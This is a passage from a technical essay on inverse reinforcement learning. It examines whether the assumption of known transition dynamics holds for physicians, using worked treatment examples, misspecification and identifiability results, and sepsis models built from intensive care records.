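# Known transition dynamics in inverse reinforcement learning, and whether the assumption holds for physicians and surgeons

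## What does inverse reinforcement learning need to know about the world, and why do games supply it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a decision-maker's goal from a record of their actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that achieves a given goal, written as a numerical reward, while IRL looks for a reward that the observed behaviour would roughly maximise. Researchers have applied it to taxi drivers choosing routes, simulated cars and helicopters, and clinicians treating patients.

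To infer a goal from an action, an analyst has to know what the action was likely to bring about. A doctor who prescribes a harsh drug may care little about side effects, or may expect the patient to die without it. The classic algorithms assume that the analyst knows the probability of every outcome of every action, and that the decision-maker believes the same probabilities. In many games, these assumptions are close to true. Whether they are close to true for physicians and surgeons depends partly on how the algorithms use the probabilities.

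### A patient, two actions and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function $R$ that gives a number for how desirable each state and action is. It also has transition dynamics, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

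In an invented example, an intensive care patient's blood pressure is either unstable or stable. Every hour a doctor gives a drug or waits. An unstable patient becomes stable by the next hour with probability 0.7 if given the drug and 0.4 if not. A stable patient stays stable and needs no more decisions. Each stable hour adds 1 to the reward, each dose subtracts $c$ from it for side effects, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

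A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always treat" is a policy, and so is "always wait". The value of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted reward that it can expect to collect:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\Big]$$

A stable patient has a value of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. For an unstable patient, always waiting gives $V = 0.9\,(0.4 \times 10 + 0.6V)$, or about 7.83. Always treating gives $V = -c + 0.9\,(0.7 \times 10 + 0.3V)$, or about $8.63 - 1.37c$. A doctor who maximises value therefore treats whenever $c$ is below 0.59.

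An analyst who doesn't know $c$ but watches this doctor treat every unstable patient can conclude that $c$ is below 0.59, meaning that the doctor minds a dose less than losing about six tenths of a stable hour. This is a small example of IRL, and the bound depends on the 0.7 and the 0.4. If untreated patients recovered with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the analyst could conclude from the same charts that $c$ is below 0.14. A doctor who always treats has no charts of untreated patients, so the analyst must get the 0.4 from another source.

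### The inverse problem

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formulated the problem for MDPs in general. They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then derived three algorithms. Two use the expert's whole policy, and the third uses only a finite set of observed trajectories.

The characterisation is short enough to write down. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and relabel the actions so that the expert's choice is $a_1$ everywhere. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The expert's policy is optimal when no other action leads, on average, to better states, so that $P_{a_1}V^{\pi} \ge P_a V^{\pi}$ in every state, a step that Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the Bellman equation (the rule that a state's value is its reward plus the discounted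 value of what follows). Since $V^{\pi} = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, the condition on the reward is

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Apart from $R$ and the discount factor, the expression consists entirely of transition probabilities, including those for actions the expert never takes. The analyst needs these probabilities to identify the candidate rewards, but even then too many rewards qualify. A reward of zero everywhere passes the test, for example, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by preferring a reward that makes the observed policy stand out as far as possible from the alternatives.

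### Where the dynamics enter apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the method practical for larger problems. They supposed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In driving, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. Only the weights $w$ are unknown. The value of a policy then depends on one vector, its feature expectations:

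$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The features can describe actions as well as states. For the invented patient, they could be "stable this hour" and "dose given". Always treating has feature expectations of (8.63, 1.37), and always waiting has (7.83, 0). Treating therefore adds 0.80 discounted stable hours and uses 1.37 discounted doses, which again gives a ratio of 0.59 stable hours per dose.

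The algorithm goes round a loop:

1. Average the discounted feature counts over the expert's recorded trajectories, to estimate $\mu_E$.
2. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. If that margin is at most a small tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
5. Otherwise find the best policy for the reward with those weights, compute its feature expectations, and go back to step 3.

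Steps 2 and 5 require the transition dynamics. There the analyst has to find the best policy for a made-up reward and then predict what would have happened under it, which no record can show because nobody followed that policy. Steps 1 and 3 need no model, since step 1 uses trajectories that already exist and step 3 is geometry.

Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learned policy will do about as well as the expert's, judged by the expert's unknown reward, but they don't guarantee that the method will recover that reward. This limitation matters little to an engineer who wants a car that drives acceptably, but more to someone who wants to know what physicians value.

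Abbeel and Ng's experiments show how much it helps to supply the dynamics. One used a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which a move failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after seeing only a few trajectories, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed. Their proven bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the number of features but not with the number of states. But at each iteration the algorithm used an exact solver that had the true transition probabilities, and Abbeel and Ng note that they did not rely on the demonstrations to learn those probabilities. Their results show that a few demonstrations can be enough when the analyst already knows the dynamics.

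In the other experiment, one of the researchers drove a car in a simulator the team had written, spending two minutes on each of five driving styles. The algorithm reproduced all five. The weights it recovered for the "nice" and "nasty" styles make sense, since collisions had a weight of −0.08 when the driver avoided other cars and +0.23 when the driver aimed at them.

### Where the dynamics enter maximum causal entropy IRL

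People are rarely exactly optimal, and a method that expects them to be will fail at the first lapse. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, allowed for lapses by considering all the policies whose feature expectations match the expert's and choosing the one with the greatest causal entropy. This is the most random of those policies, given what the decision-maker could know at each moment. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this approach as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Theorists still build on it, as in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026).

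The chosen policy has a definite form. With reward weights $\theta$, and leaving out the time subscripts, it satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If a plain maximum replaced the log-sum-exp, these would be the ordinary equations for an optimal policy. With the log-sum-exp, the policy is soft-optimal, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The decision-maker therefore takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones.

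To fit the weights, the analyst solves these equations backwards from the last time step, and then runs the resulting policy forwards to see which states it would visit:

$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a)$$

Here $D_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$. These probabilities give the policy's expected feature counts. The analyst raises the weight of any feature that the expert collected more often than the policy did, lowers the others, and repeats. Each round uses $T$ in both the backward and forward sweeps. Ziebart and his co-authors state that the distribution of states comes from "the known dynamics".

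The invented patient shows what this does to the inference. For a soft-optimal doctor,

$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{treat})}{\pi(\text{wait})} = -c + 0.9\,(0.7 - 0.4)\,\big(V(\text{stable}) - V(\text{unstable})\big)$$

The left-hand side is how often the doctor treats, which comes from the charts. The right-hand side is the doctor's dislike of side effects plus a forecast of what the drug will do. The charts determine the sum, but someone has to supply the 0.7 and the 0.4 to separate its two terms.

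Gleave and Toyer write the log-probability of a recorded trajectory as a sum of terms for the choices and terms for the transitions. The transition terms do not contain the reward parameters $\theta$, so they drop out when one adjusts the reward. The patient's actual response to a dose therefore matters only because it determines the situation for the next decision. The estimated reward depends instead on the response that the model predicts.

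The word "causal" distinguishes this model from an earlier version. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced that version, which spread probability over whole paths. This works when every action has one certain result, but when results are random, it treats the decision-maker as able to choose a lucky outcome for a modest penalty. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a safe two-step route to a goal worth 1, beside a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise loses 100. With a small enough discount factor, the path-based model predicts that people will prefer the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected return. A risky treatment presents much the same choice, so the causal version is the one to compare with medical decisions.

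### Three things under one name

So far $T$ has been a single object. In practice "known dynamics" covers three:

- the real dynamics, which are how patients, tissue or the environment actually respond;
- the believed dynamics, which are how the decision-maker expects them to respond;
- the analyst's model, which is whatever transition probabilities go into the algorithm.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, separated the first two. They list the agent's reward, the agent's belief about the dynamics $P_A(s' \mid s,a)$ and the real dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ as distinct unknowns, and they propose estimating them all together. In their likelihood each recorded step contributes two factors:

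$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t) \times P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor depends on the reward and the belief, while the second depends only on the real dynamics. For example, a doctor's decision to give a drug is evidence about what the doctor wants and expects, and the patient's blood pressure an hour later is evidence about what the drug does.

In the previous section's equations, the backward sweep describes how the decision-maker weighs the options, so it needs the dynamics the decision-maker believes to be true. The forward sweep describes where patients end up, so it needs the real dynamics. The standard algorithm uses the analyst's model in each sweep, which is correct only if that model matches the believed and the real dynamics.

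The analyst's model of the world can differ from the demonstrator's beliefs because either one is wrong. *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Herman, 2020) describes a household robot, acting as the analyst, whose owner shows it the way to the couch. The owner goes around the carpet, knowing that it slows the robot down. If the robot's model treats the whole floor alike, the demonstration looks like a preference for walking close to the walls or windows. In this case the owner's belief is right and the robot's model is wrong. An analyst might instead have perfect trial data on a drug that a doctor overrates. The analyst's model would then match reality but misdescribe the doctor's reasoning. The same problem arises when players misjudge the physics of a game.

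Textbook treatments tend not to discuss this assumption. Suresh, in *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, says that the learner typically knows the expert's states, actions and transition function, and lacks only the reward. Parr (2024), in the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, says only that the transition model "may be known".

### Why the assumption suits games

In a gridworld, the researcher sets the transition probabilities and so knows them exactly. In a board game, the rules determine which position follows each legal move. A video game is a program that computes the next state from the current one and the player's input. Anyone with a copy can save a position, try a move and reload, and losing has little consequence. Players can often see the full state, and experienced players have learned what the moves do.

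Some games don't supply everything the algorithm needs. Card players hide their hands, and many strategy games hide part of the map. In a two-player game, what happens next also depends on the opponent, whose choices the rules don't specify. Ziebart and colleagues faced this problem in 2010 with a pursuit game for three agents on a four-by-four grid. They gave the algorithm each agent's probability of moving successfully, but it still had to estimate the other players' policies before it could predict the result of any one agent's move. Even so, the only unknown in such a game is how the other players will act.

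Route choice is the best example from outside games. For the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections). Each action had one certain result, because a driver who turns left into a street is then in that street. A map supplies such dynamics at any scale, and we can expect taxi drivers to know the map. On trips held back for testing, the fitted model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

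The taxi study also shows that dynamics can be made knowable by leaving out what is uncertain. Its transition probabilities $T$ describe only the street plan and omit traffic jams. Road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn are features of the reward instead. This simplification is sensible for a driver who will reach the destination by any road, but it would be strange for a disease, where the uncertainty is about whether the patient will recover.

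Some of the evidence from games also comes from tests that build in the assumption of known dynamics. In the gridworld experiment, Abbeel and Ng produced the expert by solving the same MDP they then gave to the algorithm. In the pursuit game, the moves came from policies that the researchers had computed with the true probabilities and then made somewhat random. Such tests make the real dynamics, the believed dynamics and the analyst's model identical by construction. They therefore show that the algorithms work when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds.

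The 2010 paper gives medical diagnosis as an example of the problem it addresses, in which an expert orders tests and treatments without seeing the underlying illness. Its experiment, however, is about a car that will not start. A simulated mechanic tests and replaces parts, and the algorithm predicts the next step from a fault network with every conditional probability filled in. Nearly all of those probabilities are trivial, because if a component fails, whatever depends on it fails too.

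### Having the formula and having a simulator

An analyst can know a game's dynamics without being able to write them down. Solving the soft Bellman equations exactly requires a table of transition probabilities, because the equations sum over all possible next states. A gridworld has such a table, but a modern video game has none in usable form. The analyst can instead use the game's program to sample many next states and replace the sum with an average over the samples. Abbeel and Ng allow for this when they say that feature expectations may be computed or estimated by simulation.

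Gleave and Toyer point out that real environments are often too complex to describe in a table, and they describe "dynamics-free" methods for those cases. These methods don't need a written model, but they still run trial policies in the environment, and their derivations assume that each action has a single certain result. Herman and colleagues had already objected in 2016 that for many applications no realistic simulator exists and nobody can query the real environment either. An analyst must then work from a fixed set of past records without being able to test anything, which researchers call the offline setting.

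Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of expert trajectories rests on a general argument about averages, so it applies equally to sampled runs of a trial policy. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 7,000 runs. It is cautious, and fewer would usually be enough. But the driving experiments went through 30 rounds of the loop, with a new policy to evaluate each time, which at that rate would take 210,000 runs. A computer could simulate that many runs of the two-state patient in moments. On a ward, each run would be a real patient, treated under a policy chosen only to find out how it performs.

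What games offer can be put as five conditions to check against a ward or an operating theatre:

- The rules exist in writing, as a formula or a program, and are the same every time.
- The player and the analyst can both see everything that affects what happens next.
- Anyone can return the world to a chosen state, take any action there, and repeat this thousands of times.
- A bad action in such a trial costs next to nothing.
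- The player knows the rules, so that the believed dynamics match the real ones.

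## What happens to the inferred reward when the dynamics model is wrong?

An analyst who doesn't know the dynamics can still run an IRL algorithm with guessed dynamics. The algorithm will return a reward whether or not the guess is right. A single decision shows how misleading that reward can be when the guess is wrong.

### One decision, three motives

Suppose that a doctor treats 73% of a group of similar patients. The odds of treating are 0.73 to 0.27, and their logarithm is about 1. Recovery is worth 10 to the doctor. An untreated patient recovers with probability $p$, and treatment adds $d$ to that probability but carries a burden $c$, which covers side effects, cost and trouble. Treating is then worth $10(p + d) - c$ and not treating is worth $10p$. For a soft-optimal doctor, the log-odds of treating equal the difference between these values:

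$$1 = 10d - c$$

The analyst has to supply $d$ to solve for $c$. With $d = 0.05$, the burden is −0.5, so the doctor seems to like treating for its own sake, and the analyst might suspect fees or a fear of lawsuits. With $d = 0.20$, the burden is 1, which suggests the doctor accepts some side effects to get patients well. With $d = 0.30$, it is 2, so the doctor appears to mind the burden twice as much but treat anyway.

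We can therefore infer opposite motives from the same behaviour, and the sign changes at $d = 0.10$. More charts of the same kind won't show which of the three answers is right, because all three fit a treatment rate of 73% perfectly.

Here $d$ is the benefit the doctor expects from treatment, rather than the actual benefit. If the doctor expects 0.20 and an analyst enters 0.05 from a flawless trial, the analyst will infer a preference for treatment that the doctor doesn't have. Herman and colleagues' joint estimation of beliefs and rewards is one attempt to avoid this error.

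### Many rewards fit even when the model is right

The example was easier than most real problems, because it assumed that recovery was worth 10 and that waiting cost nothing. Without such assumptions, a correct model still leaves the reward undetermined. The reason follows from the soft Bellman equations, in which the log-probability of an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ and rearranging gives

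$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The policy $\pi$ comes from the charts and $T$ comes from the model, but nobody observes $V$, the long-run value of being in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that whatever number $V$ assigns to each state, the formula gives a reward whose soft-optimal policy is exactly the one in the charts.

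They also explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves $n$ reward numbers undetermined, one per state, however many charts the analyst collects.

Take the intensive care patient from the previous section, whose chance of becoming stable within the hour is 0.7 with the drug and 0.4 without it. If the doctor treats unstable patients 73% of the time, the formula gives

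$$r(\text{treat}) - r(\text{wait}) = 1 - 0.27\,\big(V(\text{stable}) - V(\text{unstable})\big)$$

If the doctor values stable and unstable patients equally, the right-hand side is +1, and the doctor treats because treating is pleasant. If the difference in value is 10, the right-hand side is −1.7, and the doctor treats reluctantly, to stabilize the patient. Both accounts use the correct dynamics and predict the same charts.

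Rewards that fit the same policy differ by potential shaping, which adds a bonus to the reward for being in a state and subtracts the discounted bonus expected in the next state, so that no choice becomes more attractive than before. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions. For fixed dynamics and a fixed starting distribution, the rewards can otherwise differ only where the decision-maker never goes.

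An analyst can remove the ambiguity by adding an assumption, for instance that one action has zero reward in every state. The inferred reward is then correct only if that assumption is true.

### Watching doctors under two sets of dynamics

The bonus that has to be taken back depends on $T$, because $T$ determines which state the decision-maker can expect next. A change to the reward that does not change behaviour under one set of dynamics will therefore usually change it under another. Cao and colleagues used this to narrow the set of possible rewards.

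Suppose the value of recovery in the single-decision example is an unknown, $B$. Treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.20 in one group of patients, and the doctor treats 73% of them. In another group it raises the probability by 0.30, and the doctor treats 88%. The log-odds of treatment are about 1 and 2, so $1 = 0.2B - c$ and $2 = 0.3B - c$. The only solution is $B = 10$ and $c = 1$.

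Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two decision-makers share a reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects a choice. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for "sufficiently different". Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the two decision-makers' transition matrices for action $a$, and stack the blocks $(I - \gamma_1 T^1_a \;\; I - \gamma_2 T^2_a)$ for all actions. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank $2n - 1$, where $n$ is again the number of states.

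Rolland and colleagues note that small perturbations easily change a matrix's rank, so the test can give the wrong answer when the transition probabilities are estimated from data. They derive a separate condition for that case. Cao and colleagues add that the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the inputs don't become large errors in the solution. In the two-group example, a small error in the second group's benefit changes the solution substantially. If the analyst puts that benefit at 0.25 instead of 0.30, the solution becomes $B = 20$ and $c = 3$. At 0.21 it becomes $B = 100$ and $c = 19$.

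Part of the reward also remains undetermined when the state includes a variable that no action can influence, such as the season. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can close this gap. It does little harm, though. A doctor might be happier in summer, but no treatment changes the season, so the preference never affects a decision.

The assumption that both groups share a reward is harder to defend in medicine. Patients with failing kidneys respond differently to many drugs, so they provide the second set of dynamics. But a doctor may also worry more about side effects in those patients, and then the two equations contain different values of $c$.

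### Predicting the same doctors

How much a wrong model matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Suppose three analysts study the doctor who treats 73% of patients, each using one of the three values of $d$ from the opening example. Each analyst predicts how often the doctor will use a new drug that has the same burden and that everyone knows adds 0.10 to the chance of recovery. Each also advises a hospital that wants to act on the doctor's values.

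| Analyst's $d$ for the old drug | Inferred burden $c$ | Predicted use of the old drug | Predicted use of the new drug | Advice on the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | 73% | 82% | Give it |
| 0.20 | 1 | 73% | 50% | No preference |
| 0.30 | 2 | 73% | 27% | Withhold it |

For the old drug, the errors cancel because an analyst who overstates the benefit also overstates the burden, so the difference between them is still 1. The same thing happens in longer problems. The formula for $r(s,a)$ works with any transition probabilities, so an analyst with a flexible enough reward can always find one that reproduces the doctors' policy under the wrong model. A reward built from a handful of features is less flexible and may fit worse.

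Accurate predictions of held-out decisions are therefore weak evidence that an inferred reward is correct. A wrong reward and a wrong dynamics model can still predict decisions accurately when used together. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) accordingly treats imitating people and understanding their motives as separate uses of IRL.

The errors cancel only when predicting the doctors' choices, not when predicting what then happens to the patients. They also stop cancelling once conditions change, as the column for the new drug shows. Cao and colleagues trace this point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people revise their decision rules when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to their old behaviour becomes unreliable.

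### Explaining their motives

Someone who wants to know what doctors value can't rely on errors cancelling, because the inferred reward is itself the result they want. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, have studied how wrong that reward can be. They compared three assumptions about how a reward produces behaviour. The first is that people act optimally. The second is Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value if the person acts optimally afterwards. The third is maximum causal entropy, the soft-optimal policy used here.

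Some mistakes are harmless. If the analyst misjudges how random the doctor's choices are, both noisy models return the true reward multiplied by a constant, which ranks all policies in the same order. This assumes that nothing else has fixed the reward's scale, as the value of 10 for recovery did in the opening example. The Boltzmann model tolerates more, and still identifies the right optimal policies if people choose by a very different rule, as long as they take the best actions most often. The model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification.

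Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that if either the transition probabilities or the discount factor is wrong, none of the three standard models can guarantee a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They found the result for the discount factor more surprising, since researchers often choose that number somewhat arbitrarily. But their criterion was strict, because the optimal policies had to match exactly. They presumed that nearly correct dynamics would lead to a similar ranking of policies, but left the question open.

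Two years later, Skalse and Abate answered the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), and the presumption did not hold in general. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the rewards rank all policies identically, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at 0.5 they are roughly unrelated, as most pairs of rewards are. They proved that if the analyst's transition probabilities differ even slightly from those behind the behaviour, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

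The proof uses rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose a doctor believes a drug works in 70% of patients, but the analyst's model uses 71%. Compare a reward that is always zero with one that gives +3,000 for a success and −7,000 for a failure. At 70% both average zero, so the analyst can't tell them apart from the doctor's behaviour. At 71% the second averages +100. Scaling up both numbers can raise that average to any size, including one that outweighs everything else in the reward.

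Skalse and Abate's gridworld example doesn't need such extreme numbers. In one version of the grid, every move succeeds. In the other, slippery version, a move to the right is equally likely to end up right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. They construct two rewards that are the same on average in the slippery grid, where both favour going right. In the grid without slipping, one favours right and the other favours left. An analyst can't tell from behaviour in the slippery grid which of the two rewards the agent has.

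These worst cases require a very large gap between rewards. In the drug example, the rewards for success and failure had to be 10,000 apart for an error of one percentage point to produce an average of 100. A smaller error would require an even larger gap. If the analyst has good reason to fix the worth of recovery at 10, as in the opening example, an error of one percentage point in $d$ changes the burden by only 0.1.

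Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the set must contain the true reward. Ruling out rewards that depend on outcomes is not enough, because potential shaping is still possible and depends on the dynamics through the expected value of the next state. The analyst also needs outside evidence about the size of some part of the reward.

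Experimental results are less bleak than the worst case. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who tested IRL with various models of human irrationality. Wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. A better estimate of the dynamics is therefore probably worth having, although no theorem guarantees that it will be good enough.

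### Planning new treatment

A hospital might use the inferred reward to design a better treatment policy or to extend good practice to patients who respond differently. For either purpose, the reward must be accurate enough to rank options nobody has tried, and the hospital must also know the real dynamics of the patients it will treat.

Correcting the dynamics model or the reward without the other can make the plan worse. Suppose the old drug's true benefit is 0.20 and its true burden is 1. The analyst who assumed a benefit of 0.30 inferred a burden of 2, but still correctly found treatment worth 1 more than waiting because the two errors cancelled. If the analyst then corrects the benefit to 0.20 after a trial but keeps the old reward, the calculated advantage of treating falls to zero. The analyst therefore has to infer the reward again whenever the model changes. However, if the doctor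 also expected a benefit of 0.30, the inferred burden of 2 was right, and correcting the benefit alone improves the plan.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, worked out how much performance a wrong model can cost. An expert acts in one environment, and a learner tries to match how often the expert visits each state while acting in another. The expert's dynamics are $T^E$ and the learner's are $T^L$. Compared with a learner who saw demonstrations from its own environment, the loss is at most

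$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|T^L(s' \mid s,a) - T^E(s' \mid s,a)\big|$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of the true reward, which here depends only on the state. The bound grows in proportion to the mismatch, so a small error can't cause unlimited damage. But the multiplier is large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 90. An error of five percentage points in the chance of recovery makes the sum 0.10, and the bound allows a loss of 9 when values can only range from −10 to 10. With a discount factor of 0.99 the bound is larger than any possible loss and guarantees nothing.

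Viano and colleagues also give a three-state example of the loss. In medical terms, an expert gives every patient a drug that fails 5% of the time, leaving those patients in a bad state. The learner's version of the drug never fails. To match the expert's record, the learner has to put 5% of patients in the bad state, so it withholds the drug from them. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses a tenth of the achievable value by doing so.

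A wrong dynamics model can also leave the learner's problem with no solution, because no policy in the model reaches the good state as often as the expert did. Viano and colleagues derive a condition for checking this. An analyst can treat such a failure as a warning. If charts show 80% of unstable patients becoming stable within an hour, and the model allows 70% at best, the model must be wrong.

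Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent. With a small probability, the opponent takes over and chooses the most harmful action available, which simulates the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of the learner's own. In the drug example, the opponent can produce the 5% of bad outcomes, so the learner no longer has to, and the loss disappears.

Viano and colleagues tested this on five grid environments, varying how often the expert's and the learner's moves failed to go in the intended direction. The standard algorithm performed steadily worse as the mismatch grew. The robust algorithm performed nearly as well as a planner that knew the true reward, but slightly worse than the standard algorithm in some cases where the mismatch was small. It also requires a rough estimate of the mismatch in advance. Setting the opponent's strength too high reduced performance slightly,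 while setting it too low made performance decline steadily again as the mismatch grew. The robust algorithm is designed to find a policy that works in the learner's environment, so it is more useful to a hospital planning treatment than to someone asking why the doctors acted as they did.

A reward inferred with a perfect model of the original patients may still not work for new ones. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 expert trajectories and measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics.

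When the training dynamics varied irregularly, a reward learned under a single set of dynamics had a worst loss of 0.244. Copying the expert's actions without learning a reward did better, at 0.200. Learning from ten sets of dynamics in rotation gave 0.196, and choosing at each step the set that would reveal most about the reward gave 0.126. When the ten sets were about equally different from one another, rotation reduced the loss much more, from 0.182 with a single set to 0.032.

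The IRL methods that Villin and colleagues compared had the correct training dynamics, so the poor result for a single set of dynamics comes from the ambiguity of the reward. They prove that more demonstrations can't remove this part of the loss if performance under the new dynamics depends on an aspect of the reward that none of the training dynamics reveal.

In a robotics laboratory, researchers can easily change the dynamics, for example by altering the friction or the weight of an object. Doctors can't vary their patients' dynamics in this way. The nearest equivalent is variation that already exists, between groups of patients or before and after a new drug arrives, but the doctors' priorities may vary too.

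In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider the offline setting, with records from two environments, the expert's and a new one. They solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of one kind of error from the expert's side. Estimating the reward from the expert's environment first and then planning with it in the new one would carry any error in the reward into the plan. Sampling error in the transitions remains under the joint method, and the records must cover the situations that the new policy would lead to. Tests in a sepsis simulator supported the method's predicted advantage.

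The method is designed for an analyst who has to estimate the dynamics from limited data. Hao and colleagues assume that the expert's policy is soft-optimal under the real dynamics of the environment that produced the records. So if doctors overrate a drug, the inferred reward will still include their mistaken expectation as if it were something they value, and the error will carry over to the new patients.

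## Is a patient's response to treatment known well enough?

A few narrow responses, such as the level of a drug in the blood, are known nearly well enough, but the responses to most treatment decisions in intensive care are not. No known rule gives the probability that a patient with a severe infection will be alive tomorrow on a particular dose, and the chart omits much of what affects the outcome. Nobody can return a patient to yesterday's condition to try another drug, and a bad choice can kill the patient.

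Analysts therefore usually estimate patients' transition probabilities from past records. Researchers have done this most often for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

### Building a transition table from charts

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues set the pattern with *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Their system, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They built it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients in Boston from 2001 to 2012. The recipe has four steps:

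1. Cut each stay into four-hour blocks and summarise 48 variables in each block, including age, vital signs and laboratory results.
2. Group similar blocks with a clustering algorithm. The 750 groups become the states, and death and discharge are added as two more.
3. Sort the doses of each treatment into five levels, starting at zero. Two treatments with five levels each make 25 actions.
4. For every state and action, count which states came next.

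If $C(s,a,s')$ is the number of times that state $s'$ followed action $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a)$ is the number of times doctors took that action there, the estimate is

$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}$$

If doctors gave one combination of doses 50 times to patients in state 12, and 10 of those patients were in state 40 four hours later, the table entry is 0.2. Komorowski's team set the reward, with a bonus for survival and a penalty for death, and searched for the best policy. An IRL algorithm would need the same table to infer the reward from the doctors' choices.

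Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) used the method to build *ICU-Sepsis*, a standard test problem that anyone can download. It has 25 actions and 716 states, three of which only mark how a stay ends. Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusions about medical practice from it.

The table has nearly 13 million entries, but the data behind it contain only about 225,000 observed transitions, from about 17,000 patients with an average of 13 blocks each. Most of the entries are zero or close to it, but the analyst has to learn which ones from the same records.

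### Treatments that doctors rarely give

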